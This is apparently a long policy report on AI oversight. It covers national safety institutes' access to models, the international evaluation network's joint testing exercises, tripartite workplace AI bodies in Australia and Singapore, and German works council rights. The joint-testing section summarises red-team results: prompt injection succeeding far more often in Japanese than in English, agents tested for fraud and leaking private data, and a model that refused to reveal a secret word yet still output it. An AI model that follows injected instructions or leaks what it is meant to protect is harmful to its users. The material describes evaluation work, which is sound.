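Britain once planned to impose legal duties on developers too. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. That November, according to the *Financial Times*, then technology secretary Peter Kyle said a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers do not run directly.

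The plan for compulsory testing before release lapsed in 2026, *The Guardian* reported. UK AISI therefore stayed inside a government department and had no right of access when the White House asked American companies to hold back their models in September. Ministers have since said they will legislate where necessary, but this general promise puts less pressure on developers than a bill with a set date would.

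### Whether testers should also be able to punish

Supporters of separate bodies argue first that an engineer will more readily admit a safeguard failure to someone who can help fix it than to someone who can fine the company. If every conversation might become evidence, they argue, lawyers will want to attend and the tester will hear only prepared answers.

Anthropic's model Mythos is a partial test of this. UK AISI was already evaluating Mythos Preview in April 2026, while the AI Office struggled for months to get access to Mythos. Neither body could compel Anthropic to give access at the time, so the office's coming powers may have made the company wary. But UK AISI also had more testers and a longer relationship with the company. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model in the same period, according to IAPP, so the prospect of regulation did not deter every developer.

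Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that Anthropic eventually agreed in June. By then, Regnier had said publicly that the Commission would ensure access once its powers began in August. The timing suggests that the approaching legal deadline helped.

A body that only tests can also act faster. UK AISI can publish a finding within weeks, and nobody can appeal against it. The Commission, by contrast, was still deciding in December whether to open cases over incidents from July. Much of that delay is needed for fairness, because a company facing a fine of hundreds of millions of euros should get a hearing. But legal scrutiny may also constrain testers in the same organisation, since a rough early result that would be useful to engineers might not survive a challenge in court.

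The argument about recruitment is that scientists want to do research, while a regulator offers them paperwork. Staffing figures appear to support this, since UK AISI has far more technical staff than the AI Office's safety unit. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that at least two people left the AI Office for UK AISI in 2025, but it also puts UK AISI's initial funding at more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. A well-funded regulator might recruit well, and until someone sets one up, this is the weakest of the three arguments.

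The case for giving one body both testing and legal powers is that some findings need to be enforced. Companies fix many faults that testers report privately, but it is harder to get them to accept a remedy that would seriously hurt their business, such as delaying a launch by three months while a competitor goes ahead. UK AISI can then only publish its finding and hope that ministers persuade the company to wait. A regulator that runs its own tests can act on the results without first persuading another agency that the evidence is good.

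Separating testing from regulation can also leave the body that best understands a model without the power to act. South Korea's institute may understand a model better than anyone in the ministry, but it depends on the minister to use that knowledge. The three American proposals would bring the two functions closer by placing the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which already contains US CAISI. Both would then be under the commerce secretary, who in 2025 told the institute to defend American companies against foreign rules. The AI Office combines the functions more closely. It has both a safety unit and a regulation and compliance unit, according to the European Commission, and it also promotes innovation.

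The arguments for separation are stronger than the European case suggests, but they count only against letting testers impose penalties, not against giving them a right of access. A law could require developers to admit an institute's staff and let a regulator or court punish refusals, which is close to what Kyle proposed in 2024. Engineers could still talk to the testers fairly freely, especially if the law barred the regulator from basing a fine on what the engineers said unless it revealed a serious danger.

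Such a law would also have to specify what happens to the test results, because a regulator could otherwise ignore inconvenient ones as easily as developers can now. It could require the regulator to respond to each serious finding by a deadline and give reasons for any decision not to act, much as the Dutch government is supposed to respond to its Social and Economic Council. Australia plans a regulator alongside its institute and will need a rule of this kind.

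## Sharing tests between countries

Few governments have the resources to test every frontier model themselves, so ministers and regulators will often have to rely on results from abroad. This is safe only if two institutes that run the same test on the same model get similar results. A network of institutes has worked on this problem since 2024, and its joint exercises have shown how much a translation, a setting or a misnamed file can change a score.

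### Members, coordinator and name

Governments agreed to form the network in May 2024, according to Digital Watch. It first met in San Francisco that November, which its members treat as the founding date. The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China and India are not members. The American institute was the first chair, according to NIST.

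The International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) in December 2025. Members confirmed the change at a meeting in San Diego, and the British government announced it in a press release dated 9 December, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) dates the announcement a day earlier. Some official pages use the new name for older work. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) is dated February 2025, ten months before the renaming, but the department updated the page in June 2026.

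The press release attributes the new name to a renewed focus on the science of measurement. Politics may also have played a part, since the US had removed "safety" from its own institute's name six months earlier. US CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting and will advocate for American interests, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

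The UK became the network's coordinator at the same time. It organises the shared work and leads the drafting of guidance, but has no documented power to require anything of other members. The network also has no documented secretariat or budget of its own, so it depends on what each institute is willing to contribute.

Members mainly exchange methods, software, translated prompts and the time of people who speak the right languages. There is no documented formal rule on what they must withhold, and UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* still listed the matter as unresolved in February 2026. Canada's institute has since proposed an answer in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the federal industry department (ISED). The institute wants evaluators to be open about their aims and methods but to withhold details that could help someone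 misuse a model, such as test questions about weapons or ways to get past safeguards.

Even harmless test questions become less useful when they circulate, because a developer may train a model on them, and the model will then score well without being more capable. Singapore put the questions from one joint exercise in a public repository. Anyone can now repeat the test, but a good score from a newer model is weaker evidence of its capability.

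### The joint exercises

The network began with a pilot in November 2024, just before the San Francisco meeting. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a test of a single general-purpose model as a "proof-of-concept" for international testing, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

The second exercise, in early 2025, tested two models with downloadable weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Testers used prompts meant to get the models to help with violent or non-violent crime, invade someone's privacy, infringe intellectual property or ignore their instructions. Singapore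 ran the tests in all ten languages on its open-source software, Moonshot. Native speakers at the other institutes checked translations and judged the answers. Kenya, for example, took Kiswahili, and Canada took Cantonese and Telugu.

On average, the safeguards were only slightly weaker outside English. The gap was much larger for prompt injection, in which an attacker adds text that tries to override a model's instructions. In Japan's own tests, these attacks worked on one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, so a Japanese minister who relied on an English test would badly underestimate the problem.

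A word-for-word translation or a different country's law can change what a prompt tests. One English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word for "copy", which sounds much more innocent. Canada's institute noticed that a request for the text of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* could not test respect for copyright in Canada, where the copyright had expired.

The institutes also had another AI model grade the answers and compared its grades with those of human graders. The AI and human grades differed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers. In one set of 400 answers, people found 81 unacceptable, and the AI judge caught only 41 of those. Japan's team thought the AI judge was promising as a screening tool because it raised no false alarms. That seems generous, since a screening tool mainly needs to avoid missing unacceptable answers.

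Japan and Australia ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests independently to see whether a different computing set-up would affect the results. This was the exercise's most direct check on whether a score can be reproduced in another country, but the main findings do not include the result. The overall figures come from only one run per language, although repeated trial runs in English and Japanese gave fairly consistent results.

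The third exercise, published in July 2025, moved from testing chatbots to testing agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands. Singapore led the first, which tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information. It gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, dropping Cantonese and Malay and adding Hindi. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, and France and South Korea ran variations with other models and settings.

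The better model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the other about 23%. An agent could fail by refusing a harmless task or being unable to finish it, so a failure did not necessarily involve harm. Canada's team found a related problem in Farsi, where the models sometimes looked safer than in English because they were worse at carrying out malicious instructions. The team expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

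UK AISI led the second strand, on cyber-attacks, and ran the tests with Australia and the EU's AI Office. They gave two openly released models 119 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each. All three started from the same settings and then changed one thing at a time. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse the results. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) also describes the AI Office's part.

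Small changes to the prompt or the available tools made no significant difference, which is encouraging for comparing results between laboratories. Random variation between attempts mattered more. On the easier set of 79 tasks, one model solved 45 in some attempts but not in others, and the other model did so on 39. Two careful institutes that tried each task once could easily have reported different scores. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and hardly at all after that.

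One model also did worse when the testers raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more random. The report identifies it as Model E in the analysis but as Model F in the conclusions.

Faults in the tests distorted some scores. One task referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", and four out of ten attempts failed because of it. Signs of technical faults appeared in the logs of 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. The agents could have solved these tasks another way, so the faults do not explain every failure. But an institute that did not check the logs would have mistaken some of its own errors for a model's weakness.

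The advice on token limits has become less useful. Seah and colleagues recommended a limit just past the point where extra tokens stop helping, because doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens gained almost nothing. They warned that stronger models might behave differently, and in 2026 such models were still improving at 100 million tokens on UK AISI's cyber ranges. An institute with little money may be unable to pay for a test that long, and its score for the same model will then be lower than a richer institute's.

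The US did not take part in the second or third exercise, although the third used US CAISI's version of one set of hacking tasks.

In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first joint guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It recommends that evaluators always score answers in the same way but allows them to adapt the prompts to each model when they want to see its best performance. This is sensible because a prompt that suits one model may make another perform worse. But a more skilful institute may then get a higher score from the same model, so evaluators need to record what they changed, as the guidance advises.

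The guidance covers the easier part of the work and leaves out tests of agents, tests of safeguards, studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous, and the interpretation of results. Members plan to agree on further practices, particularly for agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### What a country without a frontier developer gets

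Membership can help a country find faults in models that affect its own citizens. Kenya's institute, for example, took part in a test in Kiswahili. Some answers came back in English, and in at least one case a model refused to reveal a secret word but included it in its output. A developer in California has less reason to look for such faults than a government whose people speak the language.

Members benefit mainly from practice with people who have used the testing tools before. Kenya's staff helped analyze the hacking tests alongside UK AISI and the AI Office, which would have been hard to arrange without membership. Shared software is a smaller benefit, because anyone can download Inspect or Moonshot without joining.

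Members also contribute to the guidance. Australia did so through its new institute, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). But the text builds on a draft from NIST, and a small institute may mostly end up commenting on what a larger one has written. Singapore avoided this by leading the language tests and half of the exercise on agents, even though it has no frontier developer of its own.

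The guidance is not binding, but the agreed methods could gain some legal weight through the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The code requires evaluations to be reproducible, and a developer might well cite the network's guidance to show that its own are.

Developers make early-access agreements with individual institutes, so membership in the network does not bring early access to models. The 2025 exercises mostly used open-weight models. The American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024, the same month as the network's pilot. Even the network's coordinator lost early access for 17 days in September 2026. Members have no documented duty to warn each other if they find a serious danger, and a promise of confidentiality to the developer might prevent them from doing so.

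Some governments want more than this. *Австралия присоединилась к призыву 22 стран ввести международные меры безопасности для ИИ* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a report on a Russian technology site, describes a declaration that Australia joined in September. Its signatories propose compulsory checks before release, independent evaluation and the exchange of data on serious incidents. They have not agreed on common rules or penalties, so for now the declaration gives their institutes no more access than the network does.

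### The British offer and the Miami summit

On 30 November 2026 Burnham said he was "opening up the capabilities and expertise" of UK AISI to other countries, according to the Prime Minister's Office. The terms are undocumented, and he did not specify which countries would qualify, who would pay, or whether British staff would train foreign testers, run tests for other countries or share unpublished results.

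Training would be the easiest to provide. Sharing test results from an unreleased American model would probably require the developer's consent and, after the events of September, perhaps the US government's. UK AISI could help only a few governments without delaying its own tests.

Burnham also promised that UK AISI would publish details of new international standards, for discussion, before the G20 leaders meet in Miami. The summit is on 14 and 15 December, according to Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026). News coverage up to 5 December contains no sign that the institute has done so, although it could have published a technical document on its website without the press reporting it.

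The standards are a step towards the "Manchester Compact", an agreement on AI that Burnham wants the G20 to reach during Britain's presidency in 2027. He has proposed four principles. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

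The principle about independent checks matters most for countries that have no access of their own. Burnham had already told the UN in September that he wanted common standards to secure transparency and access, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). But "independent experts" could mean a government institute or private assessors the developer has chosen. A standard that accepted either would give a Kenyan or Australian institute no new access.

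The US, which hosts the Miami summit, is likely to resist anything stronger. A White House official said Washington would press G20 members not to establish new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Technical standards need no new body, so American officials might accept them, especially if NIST's work is again the starting point. A right for foreign institutes to examine American models before release would be much harder to agree on.

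Moving the discussion to the G20 also changes who takes part. China and India belong to the G20 but not to the network, and standards set without them would not cover China's open-weight models. Singapore, which led much of the network's testing, has no G20 seat, and Kenya is represented only through the African Union.

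## National tripartite bodies: advising government or running programmes

The standards that Burnham wants the G20 to agree on would apply to companies that build AI models. Most employees depend instead on which AI systems their own employer buys and how it uses them. At the end of April 2026, Australia and Singapore each announced a national tripartite body to deal with AI at work. Australia's AI Employment and Workplaces Forum advises the workplace relations minister, while Singapore's Tripartite Jobs Council coordinates training and grants.

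### Australia: from a working group to a minister's forum

The forum began as a working group. In December 2025 the Australian Government promised in its *National AI Plan* (2025) to "bring together government, unions and business" on AI at work. *AI and the Digital Transformation of Workplaces*, a set of briefing papers that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations released under freedom of information law, shows that by February 2026 officials were planning to present their analysis of workplace law to a tripartite AI Working Group. The minister, Amanda Rishworth, then raised the group to ministerial level. She announced the "newly elevated" forum on 28 April in her speech *AFR Workforce Summit, Sydney* and convened its first ministerial meeting in Adelaide the next day.

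The change brought in the heads of the main organisations. HCAMag's *Government moves to rein in workplace AI* names Sally McManus, then secretary of the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU), and the chief executives of three employers' groups: the Business Council of Australia, the Australian Industry Group, and the Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry. The Australian Government's directory lists eleven members besides Rishworth, including Nicole McPherson of the Finance Sector Union; Marie Boland, who heads the national agency Safe Work Australia; and Patrick Kidd, who runs a training body for the finance and technology sectors. Every appointment ends on 31 December 2099, evidently a placeholder for "no fixed term".

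Rishworth already chaired a tripartite body with a firmer legal basis, the National Workplace Relations Consultative Council. It is based on an act of parliament and meets twice a year, as Rishworth noted in *Penalty rates and amending the Fair Work Act top of NWRCC agenda*. McManus and Innes Willox of the Australian Industry Group, who also sits on the AI forum, attended the meeting described in this press release. The council could have discussed AI as one item among many. A separate forum that meets at least three times a year gives AI much more time, but the minister can abolish the forum without asking Parliament.

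"Tripartism does not, and should not, involve a right of veto," Rishworth said the day before the forum met. HCAMag read the remark as an assurance to business groups, which feared that consultation about AI might lead to a ban whenever a union objected. If that reading is right, Rishworth was telling employers not to expect a law that would give unions such a veto, since the forum itself could not have blocked a company's purchase.

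Unions cannot block a text, but they can refuse to support it. A tripartite text is valuable mainly because both sides support it, so Rishworth needs the unions' agreement more than the formal rule suggests.

### The agenda and the records

The forum has five themes: trust, capability, transparency, safety and productivity. Rishworth announced all five the day before the first ministerial meeting, and later said that members had identified them collectively. If so, they must have done it before the announcement, in the working group.

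The forum began with trust. The Shepparton News gave the example that employers might let staff have some input into how their workplace uses AI. If the forum held only the minimum three meetings a year and covered one theme at each, it would reach its fifth theme in about August 2027. The order matters to employees, and someone whose employer already tracks every keystroke would probably have started with transparency or safety.

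The public can see very little of what happens in the forum's meetings and cannot tell who proposed what. No minutes or communiqué from the meetings are documented. The department removed at least 65 of the 94 pages in the freedom of information release, including 27 of the 31 pages of Rishworth's brief for the April meeting. It mostly relied on a provision that lets officials remove material irrelevant to the request, so the gaps are not evidence of a cover-up.

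This is a serious weakness in an advisory body, because advice is all it produces. Like the forum, UK AISI cannot give orders, but it publishes test results that a journalist or an opposition politician can put to a minister. Secrecy does let a union leader float a compromise that would lose votes at the next union election if it leaked. But a short statement after each meeting, listing what members agreed and where they differed, would protect that freedom and still give people something to hold the government to.

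### The gap analysis

The forum's most important business may be the department's analysis of workplace law. Jim Chalmers, the treasurer, announced at an economic roundtable in August 2025 that the government would check whether existing laws were adequate to regulate AI or Australia needed one overarching bill. In its analysis, the department considers a similar question about labour law.

In Australia, the Fair Work Act governs employment conditions, bargaining and dismissal, and model laws govern health and safety at work. Both are technology neutral, so they apply to AI as they do to any other tool. An employer must protect staff from harm whether a supervisor or a program sets the pace of work. Neutral laws rarely go out of date, which is a good reason not to rewrite them for every invention. But general rights can be hard to use against decisions made by software. An employee who gets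 fewer shifts may suspect discrimination, but if nobody can explain how the rostering program ranked her, she has little evidence to take to a tribunal.

Officials listed the main issues as accountability, transparency, consultation, discrimination, surveillance and work intensification (having to do more in the same hours). They were also looking at redundancy and job redesign. They planned to consult the Fair Work Commission (the workplace tribunal), the Fair Work Ombudsman (which enforces the Fair Work Act) and Safe Work Australia, and to get information on risks and harms from Australia's new AI Safety Institute.

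In February the plan was for the department to finish a draft before showing it to the working group. By April the order had changed. According to her brief for the meeting, Rishworth was to ask members where they saw gaps and which cases showed the risks or good practice, before the department finalised anything. This is better for the social partners because it is much easier to get a problem into a report before officials have written the conclusions.

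One limit of the arrangement is that members were to contribute "out of session", between meetings, and would discuss the analysis together only if they agreed to. Employers and unions could therefore each send the department their own list of gaps without responding to the other's, and the department would decide which ones counted.

A slide dated 9 April lists the next steps for the analysis as "tripartite consultation, then publication". The February talking points had left publication to the minister and the government. No published version is documented so far. This matters to the forum's standing because the analysis is the only known item on its agenda that directly concerns whether the law should change.

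### Working from the same facts

Rishworth also wanted employers and unions to argue from the same evidence. In April she previewed her department's study of the labour market since ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Young graduates were still finding work, and the mix of jobs was not changing faster than usual. Growth had slowed slightly in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as filing clerks and keyboard operators.

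Her department has since published the study. Rishworth added in a later radio interview (*Interview with Sally Sara*) that the number of computer programmers had risen since ChatGPT appeared. The study is fairly consistent with an estimate by Jobs and Skills Australia, the government's labour market research agency, that AI could help with about 55% of work tasks and automate about 13%. The Australian Government (2026) repeated that estimate in its March response to a parliamentary inquiry on digital technology at work. But the figures estimate what AI could do and are not a count of jobs, and they date from August 2025, several generations of models ago.

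The unions were not persuaded. In HCAMag's *Australia urged to act now on workplace AI before rules become unworkable*, Emeline Gaske, national secretary of the Australian Services Union, said "We do not agree that AI is not affecting jobs" and pointed to thousands of job cuts at Australian technology firms. The figures ran only to February 2026, before some of the best-known cuts, at the software companies WiseTech and Atlassian and at Bendigo and Adelaide Bank.

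McPherson said some companies outsourced jobs first and introduced AI afterwards, so that they could claim the technology had displaced nobody. This would make companies' own explanations unreliable. It would affect the department's study less, because the study tracks employment by occupation and does not depend on employers' reasons. But occupational figures cannot show why jobs were lost, which is part of what people dispute when they argue about whether to regulate AI.

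Both sides may be right, since thousands of people can lose their jobs in a labour market of many millions without noticeably changing the averages. The forum is a sensible place to decide what further evidence would settle the question, for instance by asking the employers' groups for their members' redundancy records, but no documents suggest that it has tried.

Rishworth was more worried about overwork than about job losses. She cited research published in *Harvard Business Review* which found that AI tools had intensified work instead of reducing it. According to HCAMag, Safe Work Australia was reviewing the risks of AI-linked work intensification at the time of the first meeting. Boland runs that agency and sits on the forum, so the forum's discussions on this subject could reach an official body quickly.

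### The voluntary guide of November 2026

The discussion of trust led to the forum's first known product, a voluntary guide. Rishworth said in *Future Skills Organisation AI Forum*, a speech to a training conference in Canberra, that members were developing best practice guidance "with an emphasis on building trust". A draft followed in November 2026. The department writes the forum's papers and probably drafted the guide too, with comments from both sides.

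In the Canberra speech, Rishworth said good practice requires senior managers to explain why they are introducing AI and consult their staff properly, and line managers to support their teams as jobs change. She said employers should also design the use of AI with the people who do the work, because Jobs and Skills Australia had found that this brings the best return on investment.

In April she had asked for more, including that employers give staff time for training, find other posts for people whose jobs disappeared, and share productivity gains through higher pay. These measures would cost an employer far more than a meeting with staff. A company may well follow a voluntary guide that recommends the meeting, because the company benefits too, but it is much less likely to follow one that recommends raising wages.

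Australian employers already had such advice. *Bring your people along*, a page on the Australian Government's AI website, tells business owners that "meaningful consultation with workers is essential when introducing AI". A guide from the forum adds little to that unless both unions and employer associations endorse it. If they did, a union delegate could show a reluctant manager a text that the manager's own association had helped to write.

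By June 2026 an employer group, the Business Council of Australia, had also already published its own guide, which it described in *Business Council launches guide to help businesses adopt AI responsibly*. Under the guide, companies should obey existing rules on consultation, keep a human accountable for important employment decisions, and make their boards responsible for overseeing AI. It recommends stronger safeguards where more is at stake and a lighter approach to simple office tools. The council's page for the guide, *Getting it right*, calls for a workforce that is "skilled, consulted and shares in the gains".

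The council's recommendations are close to what Rishworth wanted, but they are qualified. The council recommends testing and designing systems with employees "where suitable", and the employer decides where that is. The council's chief executive, Bran Black, gave a fairly clear reason for publishing: "Australian business isn't waiting to be told how to do this." A government will find it hard to ask for much more in a voluntary guide than large companies have already offered, and if it considers a law, it will hear that companies are already acting.

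Black, a member of the forum, backed Rishworth's caution at its launch. He argued that the EU and Canada had regulated early and lost investment, and were starting to retreat. His evidence is weaker than he suggested. The EU has delayed some duties, but it began enforcing its rules on general-purpose models in August 2026, and a country can lose investment for many reasons besides its AI law.

Mining companies took a harder line. Australian employers now have to consult staff about a major change only after making a "definite decision", a rule that dates from a 1984 tribunal case. Unions want consultation to begin earlier. The Minerals Council of Australia's *Proposals to use artificial intelligence as a pretext to expand union control* (2025) argues that this would amount to a veto, because a union could delay a project by telling the Fair Work Commission that the employer had not consulted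 enough.

ACTU policy includes a "right to reject" AI in the public interest, which would be a real veto, but the council's paper goes too far in treating this demand and the demand for consultation as one. An employer that must consult workers before deciding still makes the decision, although the delay can hurt the business. The paper also offers thin evidence that the government would grant unions a veto. It cites only a line in the *National AI Plan* about keeping workers' rights "fit for purpose", and Rishworth has since ruled a veto out.

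The unions and the Greens, a smaller left-wing party, criticised the draft guide. The unions had argued against voluntary rules before the draft appeared. At the time of the first meeting, McPherson argued that voluntary principles would do little to change how companies behave. *AI For All of Us* (2026), a report backed by the shop workers' union, the SDA, made the same point: "Markets do what they can get away with". It called for compulsory human oversight of AI at work, a panel of AI experts in the Fair Work Commission, and consultation with workers and unions before an employer brings in a new tool.

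Unions did not soften these demands while the forum was meeting. In October the Australian Services Union wrote to a parliamentary committee on AI, calling the introduction of AI "uncoordinated" and centred on employers and developers (McNamara, 2026, *Worker union criticises ‘uncoordinated, employer and developer-centric’ AI rollout*). Melissa Donnelly, by then ACTU secretary, appeared before the same committee in early November and asked for a regulator with power to enforce rules on AI at work. She said workers had little meaningful consultation (Sugue, 2026, *Unions urge AI workplace protections in Senate inquiry*). The ACTU had held a seat on the forum for six months, so her comments imply that tripartite talks had changed little in workplaces, although six months is a short time.

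Rishworth has generally answered such criticism by saying that trust and training come first and that law may follow. She has said she is "not going to close the door on regulation", and she called enterprise bargaining a "great mechanism" for giving staff a say over AI. In enterprise bargaining, a union and an employer negotiate an agreement for one business, so it works for employees whose union can negotiate about software but does not help those without an agreement. When the radio presenter Sally Sara asked what meaningful consultation with workers would involve in practice, Rishworth talked about trust and skills but described no procedure. She also declined to guarantee that workers would not lose their jobs to AI.

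The government gave the unions a better answer on 10 November, when the prime minister promised a law with mandatory protections and a regulator to enforce them. The ACTU responded the same day with *Unions strongly welcome PM's AI safety regulator and regulation*. The forum may have contributed to the promise, but nobody outside the government can say whether it did, because the unions had also pressed their case in a parliamentary inquiry and before the Labor Party's national conference, where a draft platform called for meaningful consultation on AI.

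### Singapore's council

Singapore's council, which the National Trades Union Congress (NTUC) proposed, has three founders: the Ministry of Manpower, the NTUC (the country's only union federation) and the Singapore National Employers Federation (SNEF). According to the Ministry of Manpower's *MOM, NTUC, SNEF to Form Tripartite Jobs Council To Address AI’s Impact*, the council will coordinate help for companies that reorganise their workforce around AI. It will also train workers, support those in threatened occupations as they move to other jobs, and make the public more aware of AI.

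Each of the council's founders already runs or funds schemes that the council can coordinate. The government offers companies grants of up to S$150,000 each towards redesigning jobs. It also gives people who take certain AI courses six months' free use of premium AI tools. Since 1 May, NTUC members have been able to spend their union training benefit on selected AI tools. SNEF's business advisers help employers work out where AI would be useful.

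Suppose a small accountancy firm wants to automate its bookkeeping. An adviser from SNEF can examine how the firm works and direct it to the grant, which helps pay for a consultant to redesign the bookkeepers' jobs. The bookkeepers can take a subsidised course. The government is also starting a programme to train people in AI alongside their own field, and accountancy is one of the first two professions included. SNEF and the NTUC have agreed to work together to help employers find the right scheme. Without some coordination, the firm would have to find each scheme itself, and many small firms would give up at the first application.

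Australia's forum gives employers advice, while Singapore's council can also provide money and a consultant. This makes Singapore's council easier to judge, at least in principle, because evaluators can count how many firms redesigned jobs, how many bookkeepers finished the course, and how many of them were in work a year later.

But the founders set no target for any of these numbers when they announced the council, and they promised details of its members and plans in the following months. The council's results so far are undocumented. The closest figure is for the NTUC's training initiative, where more than 4,000 workers had enrolled in AI courses since its launch in February 2026. They enrolled before the council existed, so the enrolments are not a result of its work. They are also a small share of the country's nearly four million workers, and enrolling in a course does not ensure that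 a worker keeps a job.

Singapore's arrangement depends on conditions that other countries may not share. The NTUC has had close ties with the People's Action Party since the 1960s, and the party has governed continuously since 1959. The federation's secretary-general, Ng Chee Meng, is a former cabinet minister and was elected to parliament for the party in 2025. When he proposes a council on jobs, he is speaking to political colleagues and can reasonably expect ministers to fund it.

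The Australian Labor Party is also close to the unions, which helped to found it, but unlike Singapore's ruling party it sometimes loses elections. That difference matters more, because an Australian employers' group that dislikes a tripartite body can wait for a change of government, while one in Singapore has good reason to make the arrangement work. Generous public funding also helps, since an employer gives up nothing by joining a council that awards grants.

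The union federation's closeness to the government also limits what the council is likely to discuss. None of the council's three areas of work covers how far employers may monitor staff, whether software may discipline them, or what say staff have before their employer buys it. The announcement presents AI almost entirely as a skills problem. Ng promised to "stand with workers of all collars", but the federation is unlikely to use its seat to campaign publicly against government policy, as the ACTU did. Singapore is probably the better place for a worker who needs retraining. Neither body would do much for a worker who objects to a camera over her desk, but unions in Australia are at least pressing for a law.

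### Advice and programmes under separate roofs

Australia also has tripartite bodies that do practical work, separate from the forum. Ten federally funded Jobs and Skills Councils bring employers, unions and governments together by industry to plan training. The Future Skills Organisation, which Kidd runs, covers finance, technology and business. It is writing AI skills into national qualifications and studying what stops small firms from using AI. The government separately offers a million free places on a short online AI course. That number is far larger than any in Singapore's announcement, though a short course is a much more limited measure than redesigning a job.

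Kidd's seat on the forum connects the two. Rishworth said that the results of the two-day Canberra conference would inform the forum's next meeting, so the people who design courses can tell the minister what employers find difficult. But the forum has no documented budget and no authority over the councils' spending, so somebody else would have to pay for any retraining its members agreed to prioritise.

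Separating advice from programmes has one advantage. A body that distributes grants has to keep its partners happy, and a dispute over surveillance could hold up money for courses that everybody wants. In Australia, unions can attack the government's policy in the forum and still plan apprenticeships with the government elsewhere. In Singapore, one council would handle both, and its founders seem to have avoided the problem by leaving out the harder subjects.

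### Other national arrangements

Most governments have no equivalent of either body and use a general labour council, a ministry committee or a research unit.

South Korea's tripartite Economic, Social and Labor Council is established by law, which gives it the legal protection that Australia's forum lacks. It advises the president on labour policy in general and could take up AI at any time. Its weakness is that the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions, one of the country's two main federations, left the council's forerunner in 1999 and stayed out for more than two decades. An agreement on AI without that federation would have little authority in the factories where the federation is strong.

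Ireland also has a general tripartite forum, the Labour Employer Economic Forum, but such a forum does not oblige each public body to consult unions. The health service's AI strategy drew on 30 organisations, none of which represented workers, according to Kevin Callinan in The Irish Times' *Workers as well as employers need to feel AI benefit* (2026). Callinan leads Fórsa, a large public service union with an obvious interest in being consulted. But if his count is right, it was strange to leave out the staff who will work with these systems every day.

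Italy's Law 132/2025 created an observatory at the labour ministry to draw up a strategy for AI at work, monitor its effects on the labour market, identify the sectors it affects most and promote training. The minister or a representative chairs it. The law leaves the choice of members to a ministerial decree, reserves no seats for unions or employers, and provides no new money. The minister therefore could not abolish the observatory alone but could decide who sits on it, which may matter more for tripartite consultation.

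Canada's federal government has a labour and AI council, which met in September 2026. CUPE, the country's largest union, used the meeting to call for transparency, consultation and strong legal protection for workers (CUPE, 2026). Whether employers have seats on the council is undocumented. If they do not, the council would be a channel between unions and government, which is useful to both but cannot produce a deal with the companies that buy AI software.

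Britain and the US have chosen to research AI's effects on work rather than set up tripartite bodies. The British government announced an AI and the Future of Work Unit in January 2026, and its October Budget plans included money for research on jobs. In the US, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Workforce Research Hub under the Department of Labor. The experts that the unit and the hub consult cannot commit a union or an employers' group to an agreement.

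Researchers can answer some questions better than negotiators can, such as how many programmers are in work, which should not be decided by a compromise between employers and unions. A research unit with good access to tax and payroll records might have settled part of the Australian argument over job losses. But such records cannot settle whether a company should be free to rank its warehouse staff by speed, and Britain and the US have no standing national body in which employers and unions can argue about that.

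## Where consulting workers about AI is a legal duty

A German company that wants software to rank its warehouse staff by speed must first reach an agreement with their works council, if they have elected one. If the company switches the software on without an agreement, a labour court can order it to stop. The works council can read the documents, object to a particular report and refuse to sign until the employer changes that report, which no national forum can do for a worker.

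### A German warehouse, from plan to deadlock

Section 90 of the Works Constitution Act, which the Federal Ministry of Justice publishes in English, requires employers to tell the works council in due time about planned working procedures, "including the use of artificial intelligence". They must consult the council early enough for its objections to influence the plan. Under section 80, the council may ask at any time for documents it needs. Up to this point, employers only have to inform the council and listen to it.

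Few warehouse workers can judge how a ranking algorithm works, so the council may call in an expert. For most subjects, it has to show that it needs one. A 2021 reform strengthened councils' rights over AI, as Simmons & Simmons' *Germany* (2021) reported, and section 80 now treats an expert as necessary whenever the council has to assess an AI system. The employer pays for the expert, according to *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a checklist for employers by the law firm Covington. The two sides still have to agree on the details, so an employer can dispute the fee, but it can no longer argue that the council doesn't need an expert.

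Council members and their experts must keep business secrets that the employer has expressly declared confidential. This duty helps the council because it weakens the most obvious excuse for withholding a supplier's documents, which is that they are confidential.

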